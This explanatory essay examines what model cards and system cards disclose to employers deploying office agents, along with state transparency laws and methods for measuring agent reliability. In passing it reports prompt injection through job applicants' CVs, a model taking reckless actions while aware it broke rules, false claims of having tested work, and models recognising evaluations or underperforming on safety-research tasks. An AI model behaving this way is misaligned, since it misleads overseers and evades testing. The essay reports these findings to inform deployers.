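An employer that buys an office agent has no legal right to the documentation that the model's maker gives the agent's vendor. It can still read what the maker publishes, usually a model card or a system card. A model card is a short, structured document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a long report on the capabilities, safety tests and safeguards of a model or product.

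### Cards for models with one task

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that trained models come with a model card, a page or two that breaks down accuracy figures by group. A year earlier, Buolamwini and Gebru had shown in *Gender Shades* that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference from buyers.

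"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections, including ones on the training data, the test data and the results for different groups of people. The section on intended use lists the main uses, the main users and the uses that are out of scope. The out-of-scope field was partly inspired by warning labels on food and toys. A developer might use it to warn that a text classifier does not work on very short passages.

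The paper includes cards for two real models. The first detects smiles in photographs. Its card recommends it for tasks such as finding the smiling pictures in a collection, and rules out using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos judged only how faces looked. The card also reports that the model wrongly classified older men as smiling more often than other groups. The second scores online comments for toxicity. Its card recommends it for helping human moderators and rules out fully automated moderation.

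A company could act on either card. One that runs a discussion forum, for example, would learn that a person should check comments before the software deletes them. The format works because each model does one thing, so the developer knows which errors to count and which groups to compare.

Mitchell and colleagues thought their model card framework could document any trained model, but a card is harder to fill in for a general-purpose model. In its 2019 card for GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI ruled out uses that required the generated text to be true, because the model could not tell fact from fiction. That limit was honest and useful, but a vendor could not sell an office agent under it, since tasks such as matching invoices require correct amounts.

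Google still uses a version of the short format. Its 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a section on intended usage and limitations, which lists recommended uses such as advanced coding and warns that the model may hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. Every language model can do this, so the warning does little to help a deployer choose between them.

### What system cards contain

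OpenAI used the name "system card" in 2022 for a report on its image generator DALL·E 2, and again in March 2023 for a report of about 60 pages on GPT-4. The GPT-4 card described how outside experts had tested the model for dangerous abilities, which harmful answers early versions gave, and what OpenAI changed before release. Other laboratories adopted the format, and the reports became longer.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The two products are configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. The table gives approximate page counts based on the card's table of contents.

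| Part of the card | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend | 119 | 37% |
| Capabilities, including 8 pages on professional tasks | 56 | 18% |
| Dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risks, including cyber-attacks | 54 | 17% |
| Welfare of the model itself | 34 | 11% |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 | 6% |
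| Agentic safety, meaning misuse of agents and attacks on them | 11 | 3% |
| Summary, contents, introduction and appendix | 27 | 8% |

The eight pages on professional tasks come closest to what an office needs. They cover tests in areas including finance, law and general office work. These pages make up less than 3 percent of the card, and about four times as many cover the model's welfare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has a similar emphasis. About 50 of its first 70 pages cover alignment and monitorability, meaning how well people or programs can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning. The section on hallucinations takes up about a page, and the assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, puts the equivalent assessment much earlier, directly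 after the chapters on training and internal deployment.

The cards give little space to intended use. Anthropic's card has a three-sentence section headed "Usage Policy and support". It refers readers to the Usage Policy for prohibited uses and the conditions on high-risk ones, links to a support page, and names the Irish company that acts as provider of Anthropic's models in the European Economic Area. Anthropic lists the uses it encourages on a product page, *Claude Fable*, which promotes the model for coding, for agents that work "for days at a time" and for complex knowledge work "with minimal oversight".

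On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about a product called dots to the Astra card. In the change log, OpenAI describes dots as always-on agents "built to handle everything". Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a description that broad could make the product high-risk unless OpenAI consistently excluded the uses in Annex III.

### Safe to release, or suited to a task?

A laboratory writes a system card mainly to explain why it considers a model safe enough to release, while a deployer wants to know whether an agent suits a particular job. Safety and suitability overlap, since an agent that deletes files without permission is both unsafe and bad at office work, but they require different tests.

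A laboratory deciding whether to release a model looks for the worst that the model might do. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and ran the tests without the additional safeguards that protect its products. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, because easy cases would reveal very little. But OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic, so an employer cannot use them to estimate how often its agent will fail in everyday use.

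The card may also describe a system the deployer cannot buy. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for some purposes and Fable 5 for others, and notes which one it used each time. When Fable 5's safeguards detect cybersecurity work, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over, and performance drops to roughly that model's level. An accountant may never notice this, but a company whose agent reviews software for security flaws would also need Opus 4.8's test results.

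Anthropic also found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. It reports largely fixing the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. A vendor that builds an agent through Anthropic's programming interface writes its own system prompt, so it cannot assume that its agent has the same fix. The card discloses where Anthropic made the fix, which this vendor needs to know, but doesn't spell out what the vendor should do about it.

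Suppose the manager with two hundred job applications had all 319 pages in front of her. She could learn several useful things:

- Applicants could hide instructions to the agent in their CVs, a trick called prompt injection. Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside company's test of resistance to such attacks.
- The quality of the model's output varies by language, which matters if some of the CVs are in Finnish.
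- The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of its internal workings suggests that the model is aware at the time that it is breaking rules.

She would not find a test of how well the agent ranks applicants. The table of contents lists a bias benchmark, but that benchmark measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions. She could not learn from it whether the agent marks people down for career gaps.

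Perhaps the most useful pages for the manager are in the chapter on AI research and development, which she would have no reason to open. The chapter on agentic safety covers malicious use and prompt injection. In the research chapter, Anthropic describes five of the model's mistakes to show that it cannot yet replace the company's own researchers. In one case the model reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In another it said that it had tested its work from start to finish when it had not. The manager could conclude from these cases that she should check for herself whether the agent has read all two hundred applications.

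A laboratory's product documentation explains how to connect a calendar or require approval before the agent sends an email, but it seldom reports how often the agent gets such work wrong. Although the laboratory could fairly say that system cards were never meant to be manuals, customers who turn to the documentation still have to look elsewhere for performance figures.

Launch pages offer some of these figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions common office tasks, such as filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. It also reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An employer would want to know which tasks account for the remaining 27 percent, because failing to format a document does much less harm than entering the wrong information in a customer's record.

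Launch pages also leave out qualifications that the cards contain. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in none of the cases in one test, while an earlier model without its usual safeguards did so in 48 percent. The page omits a warning, which OpenAI added to the card six days after the launch, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

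Some system cards describe an agent instead of a model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, lists the tools the product combines: a research tool, a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. A deployer can tell from this list what the agent can access. The information is now old, but the approach fits the argument of Nannini and colleagues that a provider's basic task is to inventory an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

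### State laws in California and New York

Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, generally known as SB 53, made part of their content compulsory on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. When such a company releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish a transparency report that includes:

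- its website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- the model's intended uses
- any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may include all of this in a model card or system card, which means many will not need a separate report.

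New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the second such law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's. The amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's rules on transparency reports, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

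Both laws therefore require a statement of intended uses, as the AI Act does, but the statement has much less effect under them. In California, a developer's legal duties do not depend on how broadly it describes those uses. The law does not define intended uses, require any particular level of detail, or oblige customers to keep to the stated uses.

Requiring developers to publish their restrictions with every model may still do some good, because a customer can see before buying whether hiring is restricted. But the large laboratories already published usage policies, and linking to one meets much of this part of the duty. A company can also cover several items on California's list briefly. In the introduction to the Fable 5 card, Anthropic states in a line or two each that the model is multilingual, that it outputs only text, where to find support and which policy restricts its use.

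California's rule against false statements is also narrow. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A company that exaggerated how well its agent fills in forms would not break this rule, though it might break ordinary laws on misleading advertising.

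These laws also do not cover most companies that sell agents. A vendor that builds an office agent on someone else's model is usually not a frontier developer, so it does not have to report on the agent. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the law required a particular card or the company chose to publish it, because laboratories seldom disclose how much computing power they used.

### Four documents compared

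The table compares model cards and system cards with the instructions for use under the AI Act and the form in the EU's code of practice.

| | Instructions for use | Model Documentation Form | Model card | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The deployer | Authorities and downstream providers | The public, mainly developers choosing a model | The public, in practice mainly researchers, officials and journalists |
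| Legal force | Compulsory for high-risk systems, for most from December 2027 | A voluntary way to meet a compulsory duty | Voluntary, but can serve as a report under the state laws | Voluntary, but can serve as a report under the state laws |
| Object described | A finished system | A model | A model | A model and its safeguards, sometimes an agent |
| Treatment of use | The intended purpose, with warnings about foreseeable misuse | Intended or restricted uses, in about 200 words | Intended uses and users, and uses out of scope | Often a reference to a usage policy |
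| Performance claims | Tested and expected accuracy for the purpose | No field for test results | Results by group and condition | Many benchmarks and safety tests, often on difficult cases |
| Updating | Must cover changes planned at the outset | When the model changes, with old versions kept for ten years | No general rule | Change logs, addenda and new cards |
| Penalty for error | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to the same amount, if the maker breaches the underlying duty | None specific to cards | In California, up to $1 million per violation for large developers, chiefly for missing content or false statements on catastrophic risk |

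The instructions for use are the only one of the four documents that a provider must write for the deployer. They are also the only one that no company has to produce yet, so deployers must rely mostly on documents written for other readers.

New York's penalties are somewhat higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All the American amounts are small compared with the revenue of a large AI company.

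### Keeping up with new versions

System cards are easier to correct than printed manuals, and laboratories do correct them. Anthropic changed the summary of its Fable 5 card 16 days after publication because the summary rated the alignment risk "low" while the relevant chapter rated it "very low". OpenAI revised its results on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. Both companies list these changes at the front of their cards.

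But a deployer has to keep track of new and updated cards. An employer that based its staff rules on the Fable 5 card in June would have found a new card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks later. Smaller models can be harder to follow. OpenAI first covered GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its cards, now also shows an October update for Luna and an addendum dated 29 October. The employer would have to work out for itself which statements still applied.

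Heavier penalties would not necessarily improve this, because they would give companies a reason to check figures before publishing them but also to publish fewer figures and describe corrections vaguely. A law could avoid some of that by treating a prompt, public correction more leniently than an error the company knowingly left in place. California's rule on false statements already makes a similar allowance by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

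### How much companies disclose about agents

Cards for the best-known models may give too favourable an impression of what companies disclose about agents in general. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, including chat products, browser agents and tools for building business workflows. For each agent, the researchers tried to fill in 45 fields, including its tools, its level of autonomy, how users can stop it and which safety tests its developer had run. They used public documents and correspondence with the developers, and their information runs to the end of 2025.

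The 2025 AI Agent Index found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents it covered, and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. Most of the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a customer could often read a long card about the model. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools, memory and permissions that its vendor adds, which the model's card does not cover. Gardhouse and colleagues, who cite the index, argue that agents widen the information gaps between model makers, system providers and deployers.

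The index measures only what companies publish, so the 25 developers may have run tests without publishing the results. A vendor of business software may share results with large customers under a confidentiality agreement, which would help a bank with a purchasing department more than a firm with thirty employees. The findings are also about a year old, and some of the 30 developers may have published more since.

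In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies that make the underlying models on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company discloses a particular piece of information. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall does not prove that individual companies became more secretive. In the 2025 results, companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Information on use would be particularly valuable to a customer choosing a general-purpose agent, who could learn what other customers do with it and where it fails.

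A high score in the index would not answer a deployer's question either. A company could earn points by fully disclosing its training data, energy use and computing power without telling a personnel manager anything about how an agent built on the model handles CVs.

### Do deployers read them?

Researchers have studied how developers write model cards far more than how customers use them. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation results. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and downloads of those models rose moderately. Better documentation may therefore influence which model people choose, but download counts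 do not show whether anyone read the section on limitations or changed their plans because of it.

Better evidence that readers act on documentation comes from a small experiment with datasheets, which document datasets as model cards document models. Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, asked 23 engineers to think aloud as they worked with a deliberately problematic dataset. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. Those eleven opened it and raised ethical concerns earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but engineers with a short document about the exact data they are using are in a very different position from an office manager with a 319-page report on a model.

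In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied people more like that manager. Their 30 interviewees included analysts who used language models at work without formal training in the field. Because ordinary model cards mostly suit readers with technical expertise, the researchers tested cards that let readers try the model on their own examples. This could suit agents well, because an employer could run a few old job applications through the agent before relying on it. However, the study collected opinions and reactions and did not measure whether people made better decisions afterwards.

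These studies are about short documents, and two of the three predate the agents now on sale. There is little evidence on whether deployers read system cards or act differently as a result. Most of it comes from specialists, and even they skip parts. The LessWrong reviewer of the Fable 5 card glossed over whatever had changed little since the previous cards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that after reading many system cards he concentrates on what is new. This works for someone who knows the earlier cards, but an employer buying its first agent needs the unchanged parts.

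Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the cards of several laboratories into trading cards, so that readers can compare models and find gaps in the reporting. An employer could also ask an AI assistant to pick out the pages relevant to the employer's work. Either would help with the length, but the employer would still lack results for any test the laboratory didn't run.

A more direct study would give two groups of personnel managers the same agent and the same job applications, some scanned so badly that the agent skips them. One group would get the full system card and the other a one-page list of known failures. The researchers could then count how many managers in each group noticed that applicants were missing.

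## What can be measured about an agent before its task is known?

An employer choosing an office agent would like the provider to state, as a single number, how often the agent gets its work right. The AI Act will require something close to this for high-risk systems, whose instructions must state an expected accuracy. The provider of a general-purpose agent can measure a good deal before the first sale, but it cannot honestly give that number.

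OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November report on the company's own coding agents, illustrates why it is hard to give a success rate for an agent before its task is known. The report estimates how often the agents finished research tasks without human help between 1 August and 18 October. The estimate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

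Suppose an AI laboratory and a hosting company both buy an agent with exactly these success rates. At the laboratory, 80 percent of the tasks are monitoring and 20 percent are serving code, so its overall success rate is

0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% = 68%.

The hosting company has the same kinds of work with the shares reversed:

0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 36%.

The provider would mislead both customers if it published the plain average, 52 percent. It can measure the success rate for each kind of task, but the mix of tasks depends on the customer, who may change it next week. A general-purpose agent is also given far more than two kinds of task, and its provider has never tested most of them.

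Even the separate rates may not apply at another company. When OpenAI compared its agents' October results with those from March, it cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to the agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People tend to give an agent work they expect it to manage, so a customer who delegates everything would probably see lower rates on the same kinds of task.

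### Benchmark scores

Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. GAIA, for example, has a set of 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer service clerk who issues refunds and changes bookings for simulated customers.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that such benchmarks show what an agent can do on their own task sets. If an agent solved 120 of the 165 GAIA questions, its provider could truthfully publish that result, along with the date and the tools the agent had. The provider could not conclude that the agent will complete 73 percent of a customer's tasks, because nobody chose the questions to resemble that customer's work.

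The marking can also be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key or an ambiguous instruction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. On the sound tasks, agents were significantly more accurate, and their confidence matched their results better. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

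Companies also often publish scores for a model, although the customer buys an agent. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, tested whether models in a simulated office would make an unsafe change to a file after a series of harmless requests. They ran some models under more than one harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the unsafe change in 20.5 percent of cases under the researchers' own harness and in 24.4 percent under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With a harness based on OpenAI's Codex, the rate for GPT-5.3 fell to 3.8 percent, but the model also did less of the harmless work. A vendor that builds an office agent on somebody else's model therefore needs to test the finished agent, and should report both how often it does harm and how much ordinary work it completes.

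### METR's time horizon

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, tries to express capability in a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50 percent.

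In simplified form, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50 percent.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives the latest figures. The horizons of public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they double about every 3.6 months. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

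An employer would rarely accept a success rate of 50 percent. If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours and b equals 1, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about seven hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, since the steepness, b, varies between agents. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons but not 99 percent horizons, because measuring those would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

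The length of a time horizon is also less certain than its growth rate. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

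The time a task takes humans is an uneven scale of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

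A provider can use a time horizon to compare models, or to state what share of well-specified software tasks of a given length its agent is likely to complete. The measure does not show how the agent will rank job applicants, because METR's horizon tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, whereas two good recruiters may disagree about a shortlist.

The November update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like recruitment, but the results show that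 a model can have a long time horizon on checkable work and still have weak judgement.

### Running the same task again

An agent may complete a task in one run and fail at it in the next. Most benchmark reports give the result of a single run per task, so they cannot show how often this happens.

Suppose a steady agent and an erratic agent both average 60 percent on ten tasks. The steady agent always completes the same six tasks and fails the other four, while the erratic agent has a 60 percent chance of completing each one. An employer can learn which four tasks not to give the steady agent, but has to check all of the erratic agent's work.

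Researchers summarise repeated runs with two similarly named measures. A task counts towards pass@k if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and towards pass^k only if all k succeed. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on each of five independent attempts, its pass@5 is 99.97 percent and its pass^5 is 33 percent. A provider could truthfully report either number. An employer that lets the agent send rejection letters without review needs pass^5, because it cannot pick the best of five attempts after the letters have gone out.

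Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 GAIA questions and the 26 sound τ-bench tasks, and ran each task five times. They also:

- reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning
- made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, for instance by timing out
- changed the names and formats the tools used
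- asked each agent afterwards how confident it was in its result
- had a language model look for broken rules, such as a wrong refund

To measure consistency, the researchers took the share of successful runs on each task, p, and calculated (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. They averaged these values over all tasks to get a score for how repeatable an agent's results are, regardless of how good they are.

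All the models had low consistency, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

The agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. This would be a problem in an office, where one manager might ask for "the ten best" and another for "a shortlist of ten". A provider that tests only one wording would miss the difference.

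Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80 percent confidence, they were right closer to 80 percent of the time. But calibration alone does not help an employer decide which results to check. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for good results and bad ones. Agents generally got better at distinguishing the two on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest got worse.

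The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and includes only 26 customer service tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the scores may understate the reliability of agents on sale now. But the procedure does not depend on the models, so any provider could run its agent five times on each of its own test tasks and publish how often the results agreed.

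Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does alone. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable otherwise. The provider can measure the agent's success rate, but only the deployer knows whether a person will review its work.

### Errors over many steps

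An agent's work consists of steps, such as opening a file, reading it and copying a name into a list. Suppose each step has the same chance of success, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing a task of n steps is then the success rate per step raised to the power n. An agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right would complete a 20-step task about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

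| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The table shows why a small improvement per step can make a long task feasible, but it is a poor forecast for real agents because they violate all three assumptions.

Agents can notice and correct their own mistakes. If the agent in the example corrected half of its errors in time, its effective success rate per step would be 97.5 percent, and it would complete about 60 percent of the 20-step tasks.

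Errors also tend to cluster in particular tasks. METR examined a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An agent can complete more tasks when its errors cluster in certain kinds of task than when they are spread evenly, even if its average accuracy per step is the same. Suppose each task takes 20 steps. Half of the tasks involve only typed documents, on which the agent never errs, and the other half involve scans, on which it gets 90 percent of steps right. Its average accuracy per step is 95 percent. It completes all the typed tasks and about 12 percent of the scanned ones, so its overall success rate is 56 percent. If errors were equally likely at every step, the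 rate would be about 36 percent.

Clustering is good for the average, but it weakens the common safeguard of having one agent check another. Two agents that each missed 5 percent of mistakes independently would both miss the same mistake only once in 400 cases. But if both run on the same model and neither can read a faint scan, the second won't catch the first's mistakes in reading it.

Later steps may also be harder than earlier ones, for instance because the agent has more material to keep track of, so a provider has to test long tasks before making claims about them. Suppose an agent gets 98 percent of its first ten steps right and 92 percent of the next ten. A provider that tested it only on ten-step tasks would find 82 percent success and might predict 67 percent for twenty-step tasks. The true figure would be about 35 percent.

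### What a clean test proves

If a provider runs its agent 300 times without seeing a failure, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. With a failure rate of p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

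The calculation assumes 300 independent trials. If the provider ran 60 tasks five times each, and the agent tends to succeed on all five runs of a task or fail on all five, the test provides little more information than 60 trials, and the limit is closer to 5 percent.

The limit also applies only to tasks that come from the same source as the test tasks, in the same proportions. Suppose the agent skips every scanned application, and scans make up 1 in 200 of the provider's test files. The provider would see no failures in 300 trials about 22 percent of the time, and its claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent would be correct for its own files. But at a firm where half the applicants send scans, the same agent would skip half the applications.

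That firm would learn more from testing the agent on ten of its own scanned applications than on another thousand of the provider's files. The agent would skip all ten, a failure that more trials on the provider's files would not reveal.

A provider cannot draw a random sample of a general-purpose agent's future tasks, because nobody has a list of them. It can only describe the tasks it tested the agent on in enough detail for customers to judge how similar those tasks are to their own.

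### The same agent in a different setting

Sometimes an agent's surroundings change while its task stays the same. Anthropic's vending-machine trials, Project Vend, are a small example. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Claude lost money in the first trial because it sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and did not notice when people were exploiting its prices. It also offered to deliver goods in person.

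The second trial, which added another AI agent as chief executive, went much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*.

This is an anecdote, not a controlled experiment. Anthropic changed the models and the oversight together, so its better results could have come from either change or both. The comparison between the two offices is more informative because the system stayed the same, but each office was a single case.

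The loss reveals a gap in how one might test such an agent. A shopkeeping agent depends on its customers, so an evaluator who measures only its arithmetic or stock-keeping would miss how it responds to people who push for free goods. Similarly, some job applicants will try to influence the office agent. Its provider could test the agent with cooperative and uncooperative people and report both results, although it could not foresee every trick.

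Testing an agent puts it in a particular setting, which models can often recognise. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. The figure for people was 92 percent. Models and people both found tests easier to spot in transcripts of an agent at work than in transcripts of a chat.

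Recognizing a test affects the results only if the model then behaves differently. If an agent asks for permission more often when it detects a test, the provider will overestimate how often it asks in a real office. This matters more for measuring caution and honesty than basic ability, since an agent that cannot read a faint scan cannot read it during a test either. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using real files and ordinary requests, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

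An agent's performance can also depend on how people describe the task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work when a task was presented as safety research.

### Does capability carry over to new tasks?

Providers can reasonably object that customers don't need a separate test for every task, because a model that does well on many different tasks will usually do fairly well on the next one. Employers similarly expect an able graduate to learn a job that no exam covered.

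There is good evidence for this. While the time horizons METR measures were growing, OpenAI's agents also improved at the company's actual research. EconoTimes reports that between March and October, the share of tasks they completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, but that alone is unlikely to explain a doubling. METR has found similar exponential growth in several fields outside its main set of tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues report progress on work that is hard to score. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the newest models broke fewer rules than older ones.

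Capability is a much weaker guide to the level of performance. The best public models have a 50 percent horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's checkable tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of the company's own two-to-four-hour tasks. On that rough comparison, the horizon in real work is about a tenth as long.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80 percent success. Naam compared horizons that forecasters had estimated from general capability scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Naam, the gap is also growing, because performance on real work has improved more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

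Part of the gap exists because the sources measured different things. METR times people who are new to a project, and they need longer than a company's own staff would for the same work. OpenAI counts a task as a success only if the agent needed no human help. Naam is also a critic of these forecasts, and the ratios compare estimates with other estimates. But only a very large correction would close a 33-fold gap, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks specific parts of it.

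High scores can therefore justify trying an agent on a new task, and a model with higher scores will probably beat one with lower scores on that task. But the employer can't tell from the scores whether the agent will miss two or forty out of two hundred applications. The employer could find out by testing the agent on two hundred old applications and counting the misses.

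## What can instructions for an agent honestly promise?

A provider cannot tell an employer how many of two hundred applications its agent will miss, but it can tell the employer much else. It can state facts about how it built the product, such as which tools the agent can call. It can also report a success rate, though that rate holds only under the conditions in which the provider measured it. No provider can support a claim such as "suitable for any office task", so honest instructions would replace it with a warning.

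### Facts the provider controls

A provider can state the following without knowing what a customer will use the agent for:

- which tools the agent can call and what permissions it holds
- what the software logs
- how to stop the agent, and what stopping it cannot undo
- which tests the provider ran, when and how
- how much notice customers get before the underlying model changes

All of these statements depend on the provider's own software, records or conduct. The provider can check them before the sale, and if one turns out to be false, it can correct the product or the instructions.

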